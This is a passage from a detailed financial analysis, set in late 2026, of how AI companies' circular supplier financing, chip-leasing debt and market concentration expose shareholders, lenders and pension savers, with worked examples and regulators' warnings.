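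Customers have shown they want AI at today's prices, but the developers' plans require them to spend several times as much within four years. There is too little evidence of gains outside software to safely assume they will.

### Where the losses would fall

The largest cloud companies still pay for much of their spending with their own cash, and their shareholders would bear most of the loss on equipment bought that way. In the first half of Nvidia's financial year, these companies bought from it at an annual rate of about $184 billion, well under half of the cash that the four largest generated in 2024. But chips are only part of their spending, and they are less able than in 2025 to avoid the rise in borrowing that Jensen-Humphreys of Quilter warned about.

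The developers have raised money mostly by selling shares. Before November, venture funds and suppliers owned much of Anthropic. Its registration statement describes the holders of one class of non-voting shares as "primarily strategic business partners". Its stock market listing has spread the risk to the public, including people who never chose to invest in AI but hold a fund that must buy shares in large companies.

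Data-centre landlords are more exposed than the length of their contracts suggests. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity through May 2029, but either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. SpaceX could therefore lose $15 billion in annual income within about three months. A non-cancellable contract is safer for the landlord, but if the tenant runs out of money, the landlord still has to find another.

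This risk began to materialise in the autumn. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic was handing chips back to SpaceX, which had cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by about 29%. At about the same time, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers. In the same publication's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers said some AI start-ups were trying to pass on rented servers they no longer needed.

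A rent cut of that size can eliminate an owner's profit. Suppose a company pays $100 for equipment and expects $30 of rent a year for five years, or $150 in all. If the rent is 29% lower, it collects about $107, which covers the equipment and leaves only about $7 for electricity and interest.

The surplus weakens the defenders' argument that Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, but does not prove that people want less AI. Anthropic had been paying a high price for short-term capacity and planned to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity, so it would return some chips even if its sales were rising. Parekh also attributes part of the extra supply to curbs on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips abroad. If rents keep falling for several months, however, cloud companies will have more unrented machines, and Nvidia will have to pay for some of them under its promises to rent $36 billion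 of capacity.

### Borrowing through separate companies

Lenders also have a less direct link to the companies they depend on than they would with an ordinary loan. In 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged about $36 billion of debt for a company created solely to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic pays rent but does not itself owe the debt. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written while the debt was being sold in June, said the parties reportedly intended to keep it off Anthropic's balance sheet. Anthropic may still have to report the lease, so the arrangement would not necessarily hide the cost.

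The debt came in three classes, of about $6 billion, $25 billion and $4.5 billion. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the total. Broadcom helps Google design and make the chips, so this is another case of supplier finance, in which a chip supplier guarantees debt used to buy its product.

As a simplified example, suppose Anthropic stopped paying and the chips and remaining rent brought in $21.3 billion, or 60% of the $35.5 billion of debt. If the classes rank in the order given, holders of the $6 billion class would get all their money back. The $25 billion class would get the remaining $15.3 billion, leaving it $9.7 billion short, and the lowest class would lose its entire $4.5 billion. Broadcom would have to make up the $9.7 billion if its guarantee covers that whole shortfall, but Augment describes the guarantee more narrowly, as support for the chips'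 remaining value.

Buyers of the middle class of debt may therefore see themselves as lending more to Broadcom than to Anthropic. That is reasonable for one deal, but less so if Broadcom guarantees many, because the deals could all fail in the same slump, when Broadcom would also be selling fewer chips. Nvidia's guarantees of OpenAI's rent in Ohio create the same problem for the lenders who financed those buildings.

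Apollo, Blackstone and similar firms invest largely on behalf of insurers, pension funds and wealthy clients. Much of this debt never trades on a public market. A saver with an annuity or a workplace pension can own a small part of an AI data centre without knowing it, just as clients of a managed portfolio own technology shares someone else chose. The saver is safer than a shareholder if the loan is senior and well secured. But a private loan can keep its full stated value for months after the borrower gets into trouble, while a listed share falls the same day.

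### Why some critics look to 2008

John Authers, a Bloomberg columnist, is among those who compare the borrowing with 2008 rather than 2000. When the dot-com bubble burst, shareholders lost enormous sums but most banks survived. The mortgage losses of 2008 were smaller but did much more damage, because they brought down large banks that had borrowed heavily to hold the loans.

Losses on AI loans do more damage when the lender has borrowed the money it lends. If a lender with $100 of loans and $10 of its own capital has lent $20 to data centres and recovers only 70% of that, it loses $6, more than half its capital. It may then have to stop lending to sound businesses unrelated to AI. A pension fund that owns the same $100 of loans without having borrowed loses 6% of its assets and still pays its pensioners as before.

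Parts of the new borrowing resemble the mortgage finance of the 2000s. Separate companies owe the money, arrangers divide the debt into safer and riskier classes, and many lenders rely on the same few guarantors. The loans are also less diverse than they look. A lender might hold one loan on a campus in Ohio, another on a cloud company's chips and a third on a building in Texas, yet repayment of all three might depend on OpenAI's ability to pay. Chips are worse security than houses in one respect, because old chips will not regain their price after a slump, as houses may.

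The sums are still much smaller than US mortgage debt in 2008, when Americans owed more than $10 trillion on their homes. OpenAI's planned computing bill and Anthropic's signed commitments total about $1.75 trillion. Most of that is future rent and purchases rather than existing debt, and lenders will advance much of it only as the buildings go up. They can stop if revenue disappoints, whereas the money behind existing mortgages had already been lent.

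How the lenders raise their own money matters just as much. Banks in 2008 had paid for long mortgages with loans they had to renew every few days, so they failed when other lenders became afraid to renew them. A life insurer that owes pensions over thirty years can usually wait out a panic. It would be more dangerous if banks lent heavily to the private funds that hold AI debt, or if those funds promised investors their money back at short notice.

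If OpenAI failed in late 2026, the effects would probably look more like the dot-com crash of 2000 than the financial crisis of 2008, at least at first. Its shareholders, including Nvidia and Amazon, would lose money before its lenders did, and Nvidia's largest guarantees would not yet have taken effect. The resemblance to 2008 will grow each year that partners borrow to build data centres for tenants who do not yet earn enough to pay for them.

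## Share prices and the bubble debate of October 2026

Share prices gave little sign that investors expected AI developers to miss their payments when Brookes spoke in Warrington on Thursday 1 October. The Nasdaq Composite closed at a record 27,477 on Monday 5 October, the day Professional Adviser published its account of the talk. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Hits New Highs on AI Boom Optimism* reported that Nvidia's shares also reached a new high, a week after the company announced the largest share buyback in history. The next day, the S&P 500 set its first record since August, according to *US-Aktienmärkte auf Rekord* (2026).

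Profits supported the rise in share prices. Kiplinger quoted the fund manager Louis Navellier, who called the United States "an oasis" and cited a forecast that S&P 500 companies' third-quarter earnings would rise by 29.5%. Analysts at the Wells Fargo Investment Institute put expected capital expenditure by the eight largest cloud companies at about $1.3 trillion for 2027, or 3.7% of American output. They compared this with four earlier investment booms: the dot-com years, the railways of the 1880s, the electricity industry at its 1929 peak, and oil and gas around 1980. The comparison gives reason for caution, because investors in all four industries lost heavily within a few years, even though the railways and power stations stayed useful.

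Shares in Cerebras, a smaller chip maker, rose 9.1% on the Monday, helped by a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a close partner". OpenAI, the largest customer in Cerebras's order book, relies on investors to pay its bills. Cerebras's shareholders are therefore betting partly on OpenAI's ability to keep raising money, whether or not either company funds the other.

### A rise carried by a few companies

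On Tuesday 6 October, strategists at Bank of America warned in a note that the Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, was showing signs of a bubble. Their main evidence was poor market breadth, meaning that few shares were rising with the index. The Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية carried Bloomberg's story on the note as *بنك أوف أمريكا" يرى فقاعة محتملة في أسهم مؤشر "ناسداك 100* (2026). The next morning, Rao reported in *Investors warn of AI bubble as tech stocks reach record highs* (2026), on the news site Semafor, that gains for AI firms had outweighed falls in financial, healthcare and consumer companies.

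An index can set a record while most of its companies fall. Suppose five companies make up 30% of the value of a 500-company index. If those five rise by 20% and the others fall by 5%, the index gains 2.5%. A saver who follows only the index would think the market was healthy, even though 99% of its companies had lost value.

The strategists called low breadth a classic feature of bubbles and said it usually lasts until they burst. It is therefore a poor guide to when a bubble will burst. On the New York Stock Exchange, the running total of rising shares minus falling ones peaked in April 1998, almost two years before the Nasdaq did, and the Nasdaq more than doubled in between. Someone who sold then missed that gain, though the index later fell below the level at which they had sold. Low breadth can also be a false alarm, as in 2023, when a handful of technology companies produced most of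 the American market's gains and no crash followed.

Bank of America also ranked 32 asset classes and industries on a "bubble risk indicator", which combines how inflated each one's prices are with how much speculation it attracts. American technology shares had the highest reading. Bloomberg's story gives no scores, so it is unclear how far technology led or how its reading compares with March 2000. Oil, healthcare and South Korean shares also ranked near the top. South Korea's market depends heavily on two memory-chip makers, but oil and healthcare have little to do with AI, so a high reading does not specifically indicate trouble in the AI deals.

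The strategists recommended options that gain if the Nasdaq 100 keeps rising and limit the loss if it falls, rather than telling clients to sell. For example, an investor might pay $4 for a contract that returns the first $12 of any rise in a fund now worth $100. The investor can make at most $8 and lose at most $4, even if the fund falls by $30. The strategists added that clients could cover the cost by selling other investors protection against a fall. Clients who did so would have to pay out in the crash the strategists were worried about.

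### Valuation and concentration compared with 2000

Many comparisons with March 2000 go wrong by mixing two kinds of price-earnings ratio. One divides a share's price by the past year's profit, and the other by the profit analysts forecast for the coming year. The forecast ratio is lower whenever analysts expect growth. A company priced at 28.9 times last year's profit has a forecast ratio of about 23 if analysts expect profit to grow by 25%. Comparing that 23 with a ratio from 2000 based on past profit would make today's market look much cheaper than it is.

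Jensen-Humphreys of Quilter used the same ratio of share prices to profits for both periods, and his figures can be used to estimate it roughly for October 2026. The S&P 500 had risen by about 15% in a year. If profits had grown by between 20% and 29.5%, the ratio would have fallen from 28.9 to between 26 and 28.

Investors can also buy government bonds instead of shares. To compare the two, they can look at the interest on a bond and the earnings yield on a share, which is profit divided by price, or the profit a company makes for every $100 of its shares. The table compares earnings yields, calculated from Jensen-Humphreys's ratios and the estimate for 2026, with approximate yields on ten-year American government bonds.

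| | Dot-com peak | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-earnings ratio | 31.6 | 28.9 | 26 to 28 |
| Earnings yield | 3.2% | 3.5% | 3.6% to 3.9% |
| Ten-year bond yield | 6.3% | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| Bond yield minus earnings yield | 3.1 points | 0.6 points | 1.4 to 1.7 points |

Shares had probably become cheaper relative to profits over the year, but bonds had become a much better alternative. Measured against bonds, the American market had moved between 30% and 45% of the way from its position in October 2025 to the dot-com peak. This comparison shows how much growth investors were counting on, but it doesn't prove that shares were overpriced, because profits, unlike a bond's interest, can grow.

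In 2025 the Bank of England used a stricter measure, the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio. This divides price by average inflation-adjusted profit over the past ten years, so that one exceptional year does not make shares look cheap. According to Digital Look, the Bank found that the earnings yield on this basis was close to its lowest in 25 years and comparable with the dot-com peak.

This measure makes fast-growing companies look more expensive. Suppose two companies are each priced at 25 times their latest profit. If the first has grown by 5% a year for ten years, its cyclically adjusted ratio is about 31. If the second has grown by 15% a year, its ratio is about 43, because its early profits were much smaller than its latest. Part of the market's high reading therefore reflects the real growth of the technology companies. The two sides disagree about whether that growth will last,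 which neither ratio can show.

Technology share prices look less extreme than they did in 2000. Insurance Journal (2025) put the Nasdaq 100 at 28 times forecast profit in October 2025, against a ten-year average of 23. Barringer of Quilter Cheviot thought in July 2026 that technology valuations were still well below those of March 2000. Many internet companies in 2000 had no profits from which to calculate a price-to-earnings ratio.

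The Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025) explains that the index's ratio can still come close to its dot-com peak because AI companies have high ratios and make up a growing share of the index. If companies priced at 40 times profit make up a tenth of an index's value and the rest are priced at 20 times, the index's ratio is 21. If the expensive companies grow to four-tenths of its value, the ratio rises to 25, although no company has become more expensive relative to its profit.

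The stock market is more concentrated than it was in the dot-com period. The Bank of England found in October 2025 that the five largest companies made up close to 30% of the S&P 500, more than at any time in the previous fifty years. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also judged concentration risk to be higher than in the dot-com period, according to The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025). If those five companies halved in value and nothing else changed, a fund tracking the index would lose about 15%.

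Investors can use high concentration to judge how much damage a fall in a few companies would do, but it gives them little evidence of how likely the fall is. Companies that earn a large share of all profits will make up a large share of the index even if their shares are fairly priced. Concentration is also unrelated to who pays for the chips, although the circular deals tie several of the largest companies together.

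### How supplier-funded sales distort the ratio

A high price-earnings ratio and circular sales, in which a supplier funds its own customers, are separate problems, and a company can have either without the other. They compound when they occur together, because the ratio is only as reliable as the profit used to calculate it.

Suppose a chip maker makes a profit of $10 billion a year and its shares are worth $250 billion, or 25 times that profit. A quarter of the profit comes from customers who could not have bought the chips without the chip maker's money. An investor who counts only the other $7.5 billion is paying about 33 times profit. If the funding stops, profit falls to $7.5 billion, and investors who had expected growth may be willing to pay only 20 times that. The shares would then be worth $150 billion, a drop of 40% after a 25% fall in profit.

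Nvidia's accounts allow an upper estimate of the effect. If all of the $42.4 billion it invested in the six months to July 2026 had come back as orders that nobody else would have placed, those orders would have added about $32 billion to gross profit at Nvidia's margins, or 27% of its operating profit for the period. An investor paying 25 times Nvidia's reported profit would then be paying about 34 times its profit without those orders. The true effect must be smaller, since customers spent some of the money elsewhere and other buyers were waiting for the chips.

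Circular financing directly distorts the valuation of the market as a whole only slightly. At that rate, Nvidia's supplier-funded profit would be at most $64 billion a year, while the companies in the S&P 500 together earn more than $2 trillion. Excluding it would raise a price-to-earnings ratio of 27 to just under 28. Amazon and Microsoft also earn revenue from AI developers they have invested in, and excluding the profit on that revenue would raise the ratio a little further. Circular financing therefore cannot explain why the American market is expensive. It is a much more serious problem for a few large companies whose shares have driven the market's rise.

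Gains on suppliers' stakes in their customers also lower the price-earnings ratio, because most versions of it use net profit, which includes those gains. If the value of Nvidia's customers rises, Nvidia's profit rises and its shares look cheaper, even if it has sold no more chips.

The cyclically adjusted ratio is less vulnerable to both distortions, because it averages ten years of profit and Nvidia spent only 1.4% of its revenue on such stakes as recently as the first half of 2025. Anyone worried mainly about circular sales has good reason to prefer it, even though it makes shares look expensive when profits have genuinely grown.

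### Warnings from the Bank of England and the IMF

The Bank of England issued its own warning on the day Brookes spoke. *AI boom could trigger severe market shocks, Bank of England warns* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said the AI boom could cause wider market shocks if company earnings or productivity gains fell short of expectations, and that Britain had to be ready for them. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026), which takes its headline from Bailey, adds that the Bank had counted about $450 billion of AI-related debt issued so far that year. Brookes may not have seen the Bank's warning before he went on stage, but the advisers in his audience would have read about both warnings within days of each other.

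The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of 13 October listed a correction in AI-related shares as one of three main short-term risks, alongside a sharp rise in government bond yields and cyberattacks. The IMF's summary, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), describes a review of 14 circular transactions since 2023. These involved about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments.

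The equity equals 21% of the promised revenue, close to the share that Nvidia would have funded under its abandoned plan for OpenAI. Including the debt brings the total to 68%. Suppliers' support is at most that much, because Vamvakidis and Wu don't separate suppliers' loans from those of banks and bond investors. A loan from an independent lender at least shows that someone with no chips to sell was willing to finance the customer.

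Vamvakidis and Wu also explain how a failure would spread. If a company that had received investment got into trouble, its suppliers would have to cut their revenue forecasts and write down their stakes in it, and the debt in the deals would lose value. They recommend limiting leverage in AI and private credit, partly by requiring banks to hold more capital against loans to these sectors and to avoid concentrating too much in them.

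This was a clear change of tone from April 2026, when the IMF noted that some AI firms relied increasingly on circular financing but said the effect on financial stability "appears modest currently". Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI's Ohio leases and most of its promises to rent computing came after April, so the IMF had good reason to change its mind. However, 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026) reports that the IMF also thought the profits of the leading AI companies had so far eased the pressure on valuations.

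Neither the Bank of England nor the IMF has a good record of timing the market, or claims to have one. In the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025), the committee said that "the risk of a sharp market correction has increased". The IMF gave a similar warning the following week. An investor who sold everything in response would have missed a rise of about 15% in the S&P 500 over the next year. But a regulator wants banks to be able to survive a crash whenever one comes, so it should warn early and expect many of its warnings to look mistaken for a while.

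### The fall in the middle of the month

Three days after the IMF's report, the Nasdaq closed at 26,140, down 4.5% in a week. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Buckles on Fear This Boom Is an AI Bubble* reported that semiconductor shares had fallen for nine trading days in a row. The table compares that day's closing levels with those of 5 October.

| | 5 October | 16 October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | 27,477 | 26,140 | −4.9% |
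| S&P 500 | 7,773 | 7,659 | −1.5% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 51,267 | 52,002 | +1.4% |
| Ten-year bond yield | 5.31% | 5.09% | −0.22 points |

The Dow, which tracks thirty large companies from many industries, rose while the Nasdaq fell. Investors were therefore moving out of technology rather than out of shares. Bond yields also fell, so a new rise in interest rates cannot explain the Nasdaq's fall over those eleven days, although the earlier rise may have taken time to affect companies that needed to borrow.

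The trouble centred on CoreWeave, whose shares fell by 11.9% on 16 October alone. The cost of insuring its debt against default had also jumped. Ma (2026), in *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'*, attributes this to doubts about whether trillions of dollars of AI spending would pay off, at a time when borrowing had become more expensive. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told staff that its orders were more than enough to cover its debts. Huang said CoreWeave's cost of capital was falling and that it did not need a financial backstop.

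The fall in CoreWeave's shares bears more directly on circular financing than any other market move that month. Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave and has promised to buy its unsold capacity. That promise is already a partial backstop, so Huang can only have meant that CoreWeave did not need another. If lenders lose confidence in a company with this much support from its supplier, the support is not enough to replace outside money. But the fall doesn't show that demand for CoreWeave's capacity was artificial, because lenders can also lose confidence in a company that has real customers and too much debt.

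Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, was the month's most direct sceptic about the warnings. He pointed out that for three years people had taken every new weakness as proof that the rise was over, and each time the market had reached new highs. He called CoreWeave's unsecured debt "the riskier of the riskier AI buildout play", and so a poor guide to the rest of the industry. He took strong earnings from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes chips for Nvidia and others, as a sign that demand was still healthy.

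The record of false alarms is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to know when a crash will come. It is weaker evidence that no crash is coming, since every bubble outlasts many warnings before it bursts, and Cowan of Quilter had already recognized that widespread warnings can support either side. Greenhaus himself did not expect AI companies to finance themselves indefinitely as interest rates rose. He said he didn't know whether rates had reached the breaking point or were another quarter or half of a percentage point away from it. He therefore disagreed with the pessimists mainly about timing and how far CoreWeave's problems would spread.

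Goldman Sachs had been among those disputing talk of a bubble a year earlier, according to Insurance Journal. By October 2026, much of the argument had moved from whether AI was useful to how much revenue the spending required. On 14 October, the research firm Gartner estimated that data-centre owners would need a total of $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. The $840 billion in revenue that OpenAI projects over five years would be about a tenth of that, and OpenAI would pass only part of it to data-centre owners.

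Kevin Warsh, chair of the US Federal Reserve, sounded much more hopeful. At the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok, he called AI "probably the most consequential change" to the American and global economy in his lifetime, though he also warned of a bumpy ride. His remarks do not contradict the bubble warnings, because a technology can transform an economy and still ruin investors who paid too much for its shares, as the internet did.

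Warsh would not commit to a decision on interest rates at the Federal Reserve's next meeting, in late October, after a quarter-point increase in September. While he spoke, traders raised the odds of no change at that meeting to 85%. For a company like CoreWeave, which has to keep borrowing to build, the path of interest rates could matter more than whether AI turns out to be as important as Warsh believes.

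### Recovery elsewhere

By 26 October the main indices had fallen below their 50-day moving averages, which are their mean closing prices over the last 50 trading days. Many traders take a fall below this average as a sign that a rise has ended. Duru (2026) noted on his trading blog, in *Market Breadth Leaves A Topping AI Trade Behind*, that this was the S&P 500's second such fall in two weeks. The index had recovered from the first within days, so one fall below the average is weak evidence by itself that a rise has ended.

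Duru found that breadth was improving at the same time. The share of companies trading above their 50-day averages had jumped ten percentage points to 38.2%. Buyers had returned to financial, healthcare, software and some consumer shares, including the groups that Rao had reported falling on 7 October. Most shares were still below their averages, so the recovery was only partial.

The shift was the reverse of the earlier example. If five companies that make up 30% of an index fall by 20% and the rest rise by 5%, the index loses 2.5% even though almost all its members gain. Many savers would see their index fund fall and think the whole market was falling. Bank of America's strategists had said that low breadth usually lasts until a bubble bursts, so if breadth improved while AI shares fell, it could mean that the bubble had begun to burst. It could also mean that investors had found better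 value elsewhere, which is a healthier way for a rise to end.

Duru leaned towards the second reading. He thought AI shares had been losing momentum for months, some since May, but that "a bubble does not have to burst for a trade to end". He also warned that if investors began to withdraw their money from the market instead of moving it from AI shares into other companies, all shares could fall together.

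These share price moves were weak evidence about circular financing. Investors had also reacted badly to results from Meta, which pays for its chips mainly out of its advertising business, and from Lam Research, which makes chip-making machinery. Shares in both companies could fall because investors thought AI spending had grown too fast, regardless of who was paying for it.

### November

Nvidia's results for the three months to 25 October gave optimists their best evidence of the autumn. Data-centre sales to customers outside the largest cloud companies rose 18% in a quarter, despite reportedly tighter financing terms.

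Those results support the view that demand was strong, but Lucent's sales also looked excellent in 1999. The harm critics fear would appear later, as unpaid rent, unsold computing capacity or losses on stakes in customers, so these results could not have shown it.

Huang lost his post as chief executive before Nvidia presented its results, so the company held the earnings call without him. It later reinstated him. Any move in Nvidia's shares on either piece of news reflects how much investors valued Huang and how worried they were about the company's management. It is not evidence of whether OpenAI can pay its rent or CoreWeave can fill its data centres.

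Huang's departure could have affected the deals because he had championed investment in customers, and a successor might have done less of it. If the shares of customers that Nvidia supports had fallen much further than those of its other customers, that would have suggested investors thought the supported customers depended on his policy. It would not have shown that those customers had no demand of their own, since investors would have been reacting to the risk of losing Nvidia's support.

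Bailey returned to the subject in remarks published on 9 November. He said AI investment was helping Britain's economy hold up better than expected, but posed a risk to financial stability if markets overvalued the returns, profits arrived late or public trust weakened, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Late profits are especially dangerous for companies with fixed payments to make. A shareholder can wait an extra three years for a return, but a cloud company with a loan due next year may not survive that long, even if its forecasts eventually prove correct.

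The Bank of England published a fuller warning in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) on 26 November. By then, worries about AI companies' prospects had caused share prices to fall sharply, but the Bank thought valuations still looked high on some measures. It described AI financing as increasingly complex, circular and opaque, and therefore more likely to spread trouble from one area to another, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026).

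The Bank was no longer concerned mainly about share prices. It expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total and about 8% of all bonds from financially sound companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Most of these bonds are unrelated to suppliers funding their customers, but they give lenders a reason to care about the circular deals, because the cloud companies rent computers to AI developers whose ability to pay depends partly on those deals.

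Four days after the Bank's report, Parekh described a fall in rents for Nvidia's chips. That fall affects circular financing more directly than any of the autumn's moves in share prices, because it makes Nvidia more likely to have to honour its promises to rent capacity.

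## Diversification as a response, and what it costs

Diversification means holding investments that are unlikely to lose value at the same time. It was one of the subjects of Brookes's talk in Warrington, though no public account gives the mix of investments he recommended. Many savers think they are already diversified because they own a fund that tracks a world share index of more than a thousand companies.

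### How much of a world index depends on AI

Most world indices weight companies by market value, so the largest holdings are often the shares that have risen most. The MSCI World Index covers 1,248 companies in 23 developed countries. On 30 October 2026, according to MSCI (2026), American companies made up 72.8% of the index and British ones 3.5%. The Magnificent Seven together made up 23.7%.

The broader All Country World Index also includes emerging markets such as China and Taiwan. justETF's *Top MSCI ACWI ETFs* (2026) puts the index's American share at 64.6%, and the Magnificent Seven make up about 21% of the index, compared with about a third of the S&P 500 in 2025.

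How much of the MSCI World Index depends on AI is a matter of judgement. Nvidia, Broadcom, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which sell AI chips or spend heavily on them, made up 18.4% of the index. That count is too narrow because it leaves out smaller chip makers and server builders. The whole information technology sector plus Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which MSCI puts in other sectors, made up about 37%, but this is too broad because it includes sellers of subscription software that Brookes thought AI would harm.

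### What a smaller AI holding changes

Suppose an investor has 30% of a portfolio in AI-linked shares and considers cutting that to 15%. The table shows the effect on the whole portfolio if everything else in it keeps its value.

| | 30% in AI-linked shares | 15% in AI-linked shares |
|---|---|---|
| AI-linked shares fall by 50% | −15% | −7.5% |
| AI-linked shares rise by 40% | +12% | +6% |

The smaller holding saves 7.5 percentage points in the fall and costs 6 in the rise. If these were the only two outcomes, the smaller holding would do better on average only when the chance of the fall was above 44%.

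An investor might sensibly choose the smaller holding even at lower odds. A portfolio that has lost 15% must gain 17.6% to recover, while one that has lost 7.5% needs only 8.1%. Someone about to retire and draw an income may not have time to wait for the larger recovery.

The result also depends on what the investor buys instead. If the replacement falls by 30% in the same slump, the portfolio loses another 4.5%, for a total loss of 12%. The investor has then given up half the possible gain from AI to avoid a loss of only 3 percentage points.

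### Markets that look separate

Many emerging-market shares, an obvious replacement for American ones, depend on the same AI spending. MSCI's *Taiwan at the top* (2026) reports that Taiwan overtook China in April as the largest country in its emerging-markets index, and attributes the change to demand for AI chips. Information technology had reached nearly 37% of the index, a larger share than in the developed-market index in October. Neuberger Berman (2026), a fund manager, counted seven AI-linked holdings among the ten largest in June. Together they made up 33% of the index, with Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company alone at 14.5%.

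These companies are closely tied to the circular deals. Nvidia depends on Taiwan Semiconductor and memory-chip makers, so if Nvidia's customers could not pay, suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea would quickly lose orders.

Emerging markets may also be less cheap than they look. At the end of October, MSCI's emerging-markets index stood at 13.7 times past profit and 8.7 times forecast profit, so analysts expected profits to grow by about 57%, compared with 28% for developed markets. Chip makers probably account for much of the difference. If so, an investor who buys emerging markets because they look cheap is relying on the AI boom to continue.

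Sanders (2026) reported in *Memories of tech bubble rise as AI stocks sell off* that the stock market launch of a Chinese memory-chip company in late July 2026 shook confidence in Asian makers such as Samsung. Samsung and its South Korean rival SK hynix together made up about 15% of the emerging-markets index in June, so a 20% fall in both would take about 3% off the index. Investors who had moved from the Magnificent Seven into memory-chip stocks, which were among the year's winners until late July, were still exposed to the AI boom.

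Asian and American AI shares can carry different risks, despite the July fall. A new Chinese memory supplier threatens Samsung's prices, but cheaper memory would help Nvidia, which buys it. Samsung and Nvidia shares would be more likely to fall together if customers stopped ordering AI equipment.

Spreading money across industries has a similar weakness. Dallas, chief investment strategist at Cambridge Associates, which advises large investors, argues in *Has Artificial Intelligence Made Market Concentration Less Risky?* that many of the industrial companies and utilities now among the market's leaders depend on the same AI capital expenditure. For example, a utility that plans new power stations for data centres would suffer if nobody built the data centres.

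Bonds usually offer better protection, though company bonds offer less than they did. Barry Jones, chief investment officer at the pensions consultancy Isio, warned in mallowstreet's *Trustees urged to check correlation assumptions amid US tech boom* that the companies dominating share indices are also becoming major borrowers. Risk models use past prices to estimate how closely shares and bonds move together. Most of those prices date from years when the large technology companies borrowed much less, so the models may understate how far both would fall in an AI slump.

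The bonds are still much less risky than the shares. Microsoft's shares could halve because investors expected slower growth, even if the company could still easily repay its debts. If a corporate bond fund held 8% of its money in the cloud companies' AI-related bonds, in line with the Bank of England's estimate for 2026, and those bonds lost 10% of their value, the fund would lose 0.8%.

Government bonds do not depend on AI companies' ability to repay. A ten-year US government bond gained roughly 1.7% in price between 5 and 16 October, while the Nasdaq fell. But government bonds give little protection if rising interest rates cause the slump, because higher rates reduce bond prices too. This happened in 2022, when bonds fell sharply and the MSCI World Index lost 17.7%.

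### What the Pensions Regulator told trustees

The Pensions Regulator, which oversees UK workplace pension schemes, published guidance on these links three weeks after Brookes spoke. The guidance is for trustees, who are responsible for a scheme's investments on behalf of its members. Professional Pensions' *TPR publishes guidance to help guard against 'hidden' AI portfolio exposure* (2026) reported on 22 October that the regulator thought schemes might have "hidden exposure" to concentration risk.

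Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on “hidden” AI risks in pension portfolios* reprints the regulator's announcement. The regulator expects trustees to add up their direct and indirect AI exposure across the whole portfolio and test how it would cope with severe but plausible market conditions. It also expects them to check whether diversification would still work if investments that normally move separately fell together. Trustees are expected to challenge their advisers and fund managers, then act in proportion to the scheme's circumstances.

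A hypothetical scheme shows what the first two steps involve. The AI-linked shares of each holding and the falls are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Holding | Share of scheme | AI-linked part | Fall in that part | Loss to scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developed-market shares | 50% | 30% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Emerging-market shares | 10% | 33% | 50% | 1.7% |
| Company bonds | 20% | 8% | 10% | 0.2% |
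| Infrastructure and private loans | 10% | 20% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Government bonds | 10% | None | None | None |

Trustees who looked only at developed-market shares would expect to lose 7.5% of the scheme's value, but the full loss is about 10%. If the scheme's other shares also fell by 20% as frightened investors sold, the loss would rise to about 18%. In this example, the hidden AI holdings add less to the loss than a fall across all shares would, which is why the regulator's third step is important.

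The announcement sets no limit on AI holdings and includes no instruction for trustees to sell. That seems sensible, because a scheme whose members are mostly in their twenties can wait out a slump that would hurt a scheme already paying pensions. It also means trustees could complete every step without changing their holdings.

Pension advisers soon connected the guidance with circular financing. In *TPR’s AI Concentration Risk Guidance & its Impact on Investment risk*, Tapper (2026) advertised an online talk for 8 December by Adam Gillespie of the consultancy XPS. The agenda begins with the circular nature of AI investment, then covers its links with credit, infrastructure and private markets.

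### The change at Quilter's Cirilium portfolios

A month after the talk, Brookes took on a role that tests his own advice more directly. *Quilter Investors' CIO Marcus Brookes takes over Cirilium management duties* (Investment Week, 3 November 2026) reported that he would manage Cirilium, Quilter's flagship range of multi-asset portfolios, after "prolonged underperformance". A March factsheet for one of the funds, the £820 million Cirilium Balanced, listed its managers as Ian Jensen-Humphreys, Sacha Chorley and CJ Cowan (Quilter Investors, 2026). Jensen-Humphreys and Cowan had written Quilter's 2025 articles on the AI bubble.

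British fund companies must assess each year whether their funds give investors value for money. Scottish Financial News' *Quilter overhauls Cirilium strategy following performance red flags in 2026 AoV report* (2026) reports that in Quilter's latest assessment, four of the five actively managed Cirilium funds trailed both similar funds and their market benchmarks over the five years to 31 March 2026. The article does not give the size or cause of the shortfall.

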